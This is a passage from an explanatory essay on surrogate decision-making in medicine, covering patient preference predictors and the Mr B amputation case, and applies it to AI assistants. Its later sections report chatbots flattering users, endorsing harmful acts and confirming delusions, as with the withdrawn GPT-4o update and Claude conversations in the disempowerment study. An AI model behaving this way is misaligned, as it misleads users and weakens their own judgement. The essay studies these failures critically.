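Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. With $p_o = 0.96$ and $p_e = 0.951$, kappa is 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The Swiss couples show the same thing. They answered three questions about medical treatment, on which 63.3%, 94.6% and 59.1% of people gave the most common answer. A stranger who always guessed the most common answer would have got about 2.2 out of 3 right, while the partners averaged 1.9. Partners could also answer that they didn't know, which lowers their score. A surrogate's knowledge of a patient is most valuable when the patient wants something unusual, but surrogates may often miss such wishes.

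Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their wishes about end-of-life care. A wife who correctly remembers what her husband said last year may still choose wrongly for him today.

### Lives that look worse from outside

Surrogates have to judge patients' welfare as well as their wishes, and people often think life with a serious disability is worse than those living it say it is. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger called this *The Disability Paradox* in a 1999 paper. It was based on interviews with 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

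People with locked-in syndrome are an extreme case. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by moving their eyes. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the condition. They invited 168 people, and 91 (54%) replied. They excluded 26 who hadn't answered the questions about quality of life. Of the 65 people who remained, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy.

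This is the source of the often-quoted figure that 72% of locked-in patients are happy. Among all those invited, the figure would be 28% if everyone missing from the results was unhappy, and 89% if they were all happy. Someone in despair may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire, and many patients would have needed a carer's help to answer it. Even so, a relative who assumed that all these patients were miserable would have been wrong about at least 47 of them. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) likewise reports that patients' quality of life is better than relatives and carers tend to assume.

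Happy patients didn't always want to live as long as possible. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 58% of those surveyed would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia. A surrogate could therefore be right about how a patient felt and still make the wrong decision about treatment.

One explanation for the happiness is that people who lose the use of their bodies adapt. They may find other things to enjoy and come to care more about the people around them. A less comforting explanation is that they have *adaptive preferences*, meaning they have stopped wanting things because they can't have them. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

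The survey doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Bruno and colleagues asked patients to rate their lives on a scale from −5 (the worst period they had ever had) to +5 (the best period of their life before the illness). This makes it less likely that patients were just comparing themselves with others who were paralysed. But a patient who has discovered a love of audiobooks and one who has given up hoping for anything could both answer +3. Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, as one would expect under either explanation. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues followed 39 patients over six years, and nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. This result also fits both explanations, and it leaves out patients who died before the second survey.

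It would help to know what patients do when they get new options. If someone who says she doesn't miss conversation starts using a speech device all day, her earlier contentment was a poor guide to what she would have chosen. If she tries the device and puts it away, there is more reason to believe her. People still disagree about whether happiness counts for less when it depends on wanting less. Almost everyone has adapted to some limit, and few people are sad that they can't fly, for example. A much more capable AI might misjudge ordinary human contentment the way some outsiders misjudge the contentment of disabled people.

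Adaptation also complicates substituted judgement. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* points out that patients may judge their lives by different standards after an injury, so a surrogate who faithfully applies the old standards may misjudge the present patient. It adds that a patient who is dissatisfied with life overall may still enjoy much of it from moment to moment.

### Software that predicts patients' wishes

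Since relatives are wrong about a third of the time, some ethicists have proposed using software. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with a similar age, religion, education and other traits. Doctors might use it to aid discussion, or as a default that the surrogate could overrule. Critics objected that it would treat the patient as a typical member of a group.

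Earp and colleagues, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), proposed a version for individuals. Developers would train a language model on a person's emails, medical records, blog posts and answers to questions about values, and surrogates could then ask it what the person would want. As of April 2026, the researchers were still working on a prototype, but others have tested simpler predictors:

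| Predictor | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on survey data | 1,811 Swiss adults' wishes about resuscitation | up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, shown 28 earlier choices | 50 synthetic cancer patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, shown 1 earlier choice | 605 synthetic kidney patients | 75.5% |
| GPT-4, shown 5 earlier choices | 605 synthetic kidney patients | 80.0% |

The first row comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), whose program predicted people's preferences more accurately than their own partners did. But in the sample that Meier and colleagues took from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation, so a program that predicted yes for everyone would have been right roughly 63% of the time, and the actual program did only modestly better than that.

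The other rows come from Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, and from their 2026 conference poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* The researchers simulated the synthetic patients from real patients' answers, and for the kidney patients they used a statistical model closely related to the Boltzmann model. GPT-4 therefore had to recover the pattern of a fairly simple formula, which may be much easier than predicting what a frightened person would decide. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

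Nobody can fully check such a predictor on the patients who need it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that a patient who dies can't confirm the choice, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend comparing predictors with relatives on hypothetical scenarios, and testing predictions for people close to losing the ability to decide.

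A different objection is that even a correct prediction is not the person's decision. A man may be certain that his girlfriend would agree to marry him, but he still has to ask. Drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive, a document giving instructions for future treatment, is a choice and not just evidence of what the person would probably have chosen. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, also denies that respecting people's autonomy amounts to satisfying their preferences. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that a prediction can still help when there is no directive, particularly if the patient has no relatives.

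Their reply seems right for patients who can no longer decide, since the alternative is usually someone else's guess. It doesn't support using a predictor in place of someone who could be asked. They also discuss a suggestion that the software could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, which the person could then correct and approve. This would partly meet the objection by turning the prediction into the person's own decision, provided that the person reads the draft properly before approving it.

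*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor adds little in practice. If a man once emailed a friend that he would never want to live without being able to talk, his family could read the email themselves. A predictor might still help them find it among thirty years of correspondence.

### What the law asks of a surrogate

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for making these decisions. A surrogate should first follow any wishes the patient expressed while able to decide. If there are none, the surrogate should use the patient's values and past choices to work out what the patient would have wanted. If those are unknown too, or the patient was never able to decide, the surrogate should do what is best for the patient, a standard called *best interests*.

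English law applies a best-interests standard to every adult who can't make a decision, but defines best interests broadly. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever decides must consider the person's past and present wishes, their beliefs and values, and anything else they would have been likely to consider. The person should also take part as fully as possible. These rules apply only once someone has shown that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Others must first have tried all practicable ways to help the person decide, and a foolish decision doesn't prove a lack of capacity.

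The United Nations disability convention, adopted in 2006, goes further by requiring countries to respect the "rights, will and preferences" of disabled people when supporting them in legal decisions. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention said that best interests should no longer be the standard for adults. If nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, those deciding should use the *best interpretation of will and preferences*, which means judging what the person would want rather than what would be good for them.

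Critics doubt that this can cover every case. Suppose a woman has had a profound intellectual disability since birth and shows only comfort and distress. Her carers may be able to interpret a great deal about what she wants in food and company, but nothing she has shown them indicates whether she would accept a risky heart operation. They would probably decide based on what was good for her and call that an interpretation. The psychiatrist George Szmukler also points out that a person's will, meaning their settled values, can conflict with what they prefer at the moment. Canada and Australia both formally stated that they understood the convention to allow others to decide for someone in some circumstances.

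The critics are right that no one can interpret a person's wishes without some evidence of them. The committee's standard is still useful because it makes people look for that evidence before relying on their own view of a good life.

For children, the law keeps the best-interests standard and adds a right to be heard. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and gives any child who can form views the right to express them and have them given weight according to "age and maturity". The committee that monitors the convention says that even very young children can express views through play, drawing and facial expressions. A toddler's objection to a vaccination therefore deserves attention, though it doesn't settle the matter. A child's views count for more as the child gets older, and *Paediatric Preference Prediction* holds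 that doctors should respect the wishes of older adolescents with decision-making capacity much as they would those of adults.

### The man who heard angels

In September 2015, in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, an English hospital trust asked Mr Justice Peter Jackson for permission to amputate a 73-year-old man's foot against his will. Mr B had lived with serious mental illness for about fifty years and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He had lived alone in a flat, browsed charity shops, and collected books, clocks and radios. He also had diabetes, and a severe infection from an ulcer on his foot had spread to the bone. A surgeon expected him to die within a week or two without the operation. One doctor's very approximate guess was that he might live for about three years with it.

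Everyone involved agreed that Mr B couldn't make the decision himself. He thought the foot would heal if people let him use it. He didn't take his medication when the voices told him not to. He had told a visitor that the Lord didn't want him to lose his leg.

The trust argued that Mr B's wishes should count for very little because they were so closely connected with his illness. The Official Solicitor, who represented him, disagreed about that but also supported the operation, on a very fine balance. An independent psychiatrist supported it too, but admitted he didn't really know where the balance lay and felt more comfortable morally opting for life. The surgeon said patients like Mr B usually came to terms with losing a limb.

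Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked to him for more than an hour. Mr B said that he wasn't afraid to die, that the angels had told him he was going to heaven, and that he didn't want to go into a nursing home, where his partner had died. He also said, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation."

That last statement matters because Mr B was wrong about his foot. If he had refused only because he expected it to heal, the judge could have treated the refusal as a factual mistake, much as the owner treats the dog's fear of the clinic. But he refused on the assumption that he would die, so correcting the mistake would probably not have changed his answer.

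Jackson refused permission to amputate. He accepted the strong presumption in favour of keeping people alive, and that Mr B might adapt to losing his foot. But doctors would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, and keep him sedated for some time afterwards. Mr B would never have lived in his own home again. He would have believed that the doctors had acted against the Lord's wishes, and the missing foot would have reminded him of it constantly. Jackson wrote that there is "a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them." If Mr B changed his mind, the operation could still go ahead.

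The judge gave weight to Mr B's faith, which didn't require believing in the angels himself. He reasoned that a person's beliefs matter to them whether or not they have a mental illness, and that it would be wrong to discount those beliefs automatically. He also declined to ask what Mr B would have wanted without his illness, which he thought made no more sense than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart". This repeats the earlier doubt about informed preferences. After fifty years, a Mr B who had never heard voices would have been a different person, whose wishes would have been a poor reason to amputate the real Mr B's foot.

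The decision could have been wrong. Mr B might have been glad to have three more years, as the surgeon's other patients apparently were, and the psychiatrist expected colleagues to disagree widely about what was best. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, had proposed following the wishes of someone without capacity unless there was good reason not to. Jackson rejected this because he thought people would then just argue about what counted as a good reason.

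### Surrogates with less in common

Relatives have advantages over a more distant assistant because they have the same kind of body as the patient, usually speak the same language, and may have lived with the patient for forty years. When they don't know what the patient wants, they often assume the patient wants what they would want. This causes some of their mistakes, but it works reasonably well because people's wishes are so similar. An assistant that had never been ill or afraid of dying couldn't rely on that assumption, so if relatives are wrong in a third of cases, it might do considerably worse.

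The Swiss program is a partial counterexample. It has no body and had never met the people in the survey, yet it predicted their wishes better than their partners did. It could do this because 1,811 people had already answered a question they could understand, about resuscitation. If people had no concept of an option, nobody could collect such answers about it or tell whether a prediction was right.

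English law would also treat people served by a very capable AI differently from Mr B. Under the Act, an adult lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment of the mind or brain, so a healthy adult who couldn't follow an AI's medical proposal, however good the explanation, would still have the right to refuse it. The law therefore gives people a say even when they are likely to judge badly, whereas the simple rule for deferring in the section on formal models has the assistant consult people less as they become worse at judging its plans. But this right covers treatment of a person's own body, and many things a powerful AI might do would never require any one person's consent.

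Such an assistant could still do some of what Jackson did. He couldn't get Mr B to weigh the medical evidence, but Mr B understood dying, losing a leg and living in a nursing home, and had clear views about all three. An assistant whose plan was too complicated to explain could look for consequences people do understand and ask about those.

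## What AI assistants in use do for and to their users

The companies behind social media feeds and chatbots serve hundreds of millions of people and learn what those people want mostly from clicks, ratings and messages, whereas Mr Justice Jackson had one man's wishes to consider and could visit him in hospital to ask about them. The companies' systems already exceed their users in some respects. A feed's ranking algorithm can sort through far more posts than anyone could read, and a chatbot can draft a legal letter in seconds. Users still know much more about their own lives, but some of the problems from earlier sections already appear in practice.

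### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, served people's revealed preferences by showing them posts it predicted they would reply to, repost or linger over. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of the algorithm that February with 806 American users. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

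The second set matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however a company ranks them. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the recent tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
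| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but it failed them on politics. A company that used time on the site to measure what users wanted would have missed this problem, because people will read an infuriating post to the end, and even answer it, without wanting another. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

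Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preferences. From the twenty or so tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten the user most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, and made readers happier. But hostility fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents.

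A feed that gave people what they said they wanted could therefore still be bad for bystanders, here the people on the other side. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Users had given many tweets the same rating, and breaking these ties in favour of the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. This method followed users' ratings and applied a social aim only when those ratings were tied.

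The re-ranking had only twenty tweets per user, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so a feed with more to choose from might do better. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, and it is unclear whether those reactions last. Other researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation. A stated preference is also not necessarily an informed one, since someone who says yes to a tweet is judging that tweet, and probably not what a year of similar ones would do to them.

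### Flattery

Chatbot developers also train their models on what users say they like. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed almost anything they proposed. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update anyway because it did well on the standard tests and the users who tried it liked it.

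AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o, and how it affected people who asked for advice. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was "48% higher". If this is a proportional increase, the models endorsed about 58%. But the chart labels describe differences from the human rate, which suggests that the increase is 48 percentage points and the models' rate about 87%. These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, and a typical model took a side on only about 885 of the requests.

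The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side, but a typical model took a side on only about a fifth of the statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten overall.

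Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made flattering or critical. The table compares participants who got flattering responses with those who got critical ones.

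| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't significantly weaken its effect on them.

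People still rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. After the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. A developer that trained a model on such ratings would make it more flattering, as OpenAI did.

The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement, so the results can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The findings are still good evidence that an assistant's verdict on a quarrel can change what people intend to do about it. This also matters to the other person in the quarrel, whom the flattering replies were less likely to mention.

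### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Experiments like these show what flattery can do, but not how often it does harm in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1,499,397 conversations between people and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition differs from the measure of influence that programmers have used to train assistants, because a person can have great influence while acting on a delusion.

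To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. One Claude model discarded those with little bearing on the question, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". It mostly rated *potential*, meaning whether the conversation could disempower the user, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. In moderate and severe cases, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The table combines the paper's figures with the more detailed ones in Anthropic's summary.

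| Kind of distortion | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | User relies on Claude to say what is right | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | User hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In the paper, the rate including moderate cases is about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. (A chart in the company's summary shows about 9.5% for relationships.) In some of the worst conversations, users described being watched or followed, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" while their stories grew more elaborate. In others, people asked what to say to a partner, sent what Claude wrote, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

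Users had mostly asked for this help, unlike Conitzer's ants, which never asked for anteater farms. The users invited the assistant to decide for them by asking whether they were wrong or what they should do, and they seldom argued with the answer.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

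The comparison is weak evidence that people like being told what to do until they follow the advice, because the researchers compared different conversations rather than asking the same people twice. They also used regret as one of the signs that something had gone wrong, and a conversation in which someone writes "you made me do stupid things" will naturally get a low rating. The low ratings for distorted value judgements are especially uncertain, since the researchers couldn't find any confirmed examples on which to check that classifier. The result for false beliefs doesn't have the problem with regret, and is more worrying. These users had little reason to complain, because they still believed what Claude had told them.

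The rates are also rough. The researchers checked the main classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. On a four-level scale, it gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The study counted about 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion. Wrongly marking 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe would produce nearly that many, and 50 conversations are too few to rule out such an error. The study may also have missed cases, because its first filter dropped about 12% of the moderate and severe ones in a test, and people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models, though two of the four researchers have outside affiliations.

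A reply can also have the potential to harm a user without harming them. In one test conversation that Sharma and colleagues made up, an overworked user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop work, eat something and then do 45 minutes on the report. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows best and asks which option sounds more doable. The researchers' grader counted the first reply as supporting disempowerment. A model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer scored it much higher than the second, and most people in the user's position would probably prefer it too. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't necessarily a problem.

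### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Both address when an assistant should do what someone asks and when it should consider the reason for the request, which is the question in the hungry user example.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec document on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Users direct the model's work within limits set by developers, who work within limits set by OpenAI. The model should also use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person means beyond the literal wording of a request, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*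 (2026). Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, including bystanders.

Anthropic gives more attention to users' long-term good. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (January 2026) count the user's well-being as part of helping them. They want Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to keep people coming back the way apps designed to hold attention do. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other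 people to turn to.

The constitution also tells Claude to respect choices it wouldn't make. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then fix it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks about it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting that person's autonomy.

Suppose a user asks at midnight for a furious message to their sister. Under OpenAI's Spec, the user directs the work, so the model would presumably write it. But if the user had said last week that they hoped to make peace before their mother's birthday, the model should take that into account as evidence of what they intend. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would have the same reason to mention the birthday. It would also have a reason to raise the matter even if the user had never spoken of making peace, because a family rift may be bad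 for them. Either model could voice a doubt and then write the message, so the documents differ more in their reasons than in what they would have a model do here.

Neither settles how strongly to object, or whether to object again the next night. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

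### Paternalism and harmful compliance

A model that looks beyond what a user asks for may replace the user's idea of a good life with its developer's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as a reason for having models follow instructions instead of acting on the company's own view of what benefits society. The worry is more serious for a chatbot than for an overbearing doctor, because one company's view could reach hundreds of millions of people. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if the aim is to help.

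The opposite worry is that a model will do what a person asks even when it is bad for them. Users who tried the withdrawn GPT-4o update liked it, and users also liked the conversations in which Claude confirmed false beliefs. An assistant that treated approval as proof of good service would have learned to behave more like that update and to confirm more false beliefs.

In most everyday cases, an assistant can address both worries by disagreeing honestly and then helping. The user hears the objection and still makes the decision. This is roughly what a good friend does, and the objection takes only a few seconds to read. This approach also avoids treating every request for a decision as a sign of a problem, which would mean questioning a user who only wanted help choosing lunch.

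It works less well for someone whose judgement is temporarily badly impaired. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before empowerment in these cases. But a model with access to only one conversation may struggle to tell a crisis from a bad day, and if it guesses wrongly it will either patronise an adult or fail someone in danger.

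### Complaining, comparing and leaving

Unlike the players in the Minecraft experiment, these users had their own goals, and nobody had told them what counted as success. Observing them can reveal harms that no researcher thought to test for and give a rough estimate of how common those harms are. But it can't show what they would have done without the assistant. For example, someone who sent an angry message that Claude wrote might have written a worse one alone. Randomised trials are better for this, and two that Sharma and colleagues cite found no discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being from sustained conversations with AI. Such trials would need to follow people long enough to find out whether they still approve of what they did.

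Users of today's assistants also have protections that ants and infants lack. They can complain, and after the GPT-4o update many posted examples of the model's flattery online while OpenAI was deciding what to do. They can ask a second chatbot the same question or show the answer to a friend. They can stop using a product, which gives its developer a reason to fix whatever annoys them.

Being able to leave protects people best against an assistant that disappoints them. But in the flattery experiments, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less likely to apologise. A company whose model disagreed with users more often might lose some of them to a more flattering competitor, which is partly why Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Comparing answers from two chatbots may not help much either, since all 11 models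 they tested flattered users to some degree.

Complaints have a similar weakness, because people complain only when they notice that something is wrong. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him won't report the chatbot. His sister might, since she can see that the neighbours are doing nothing unusual. For now, there is nearly always someone like her who understands the subject well enough to object.
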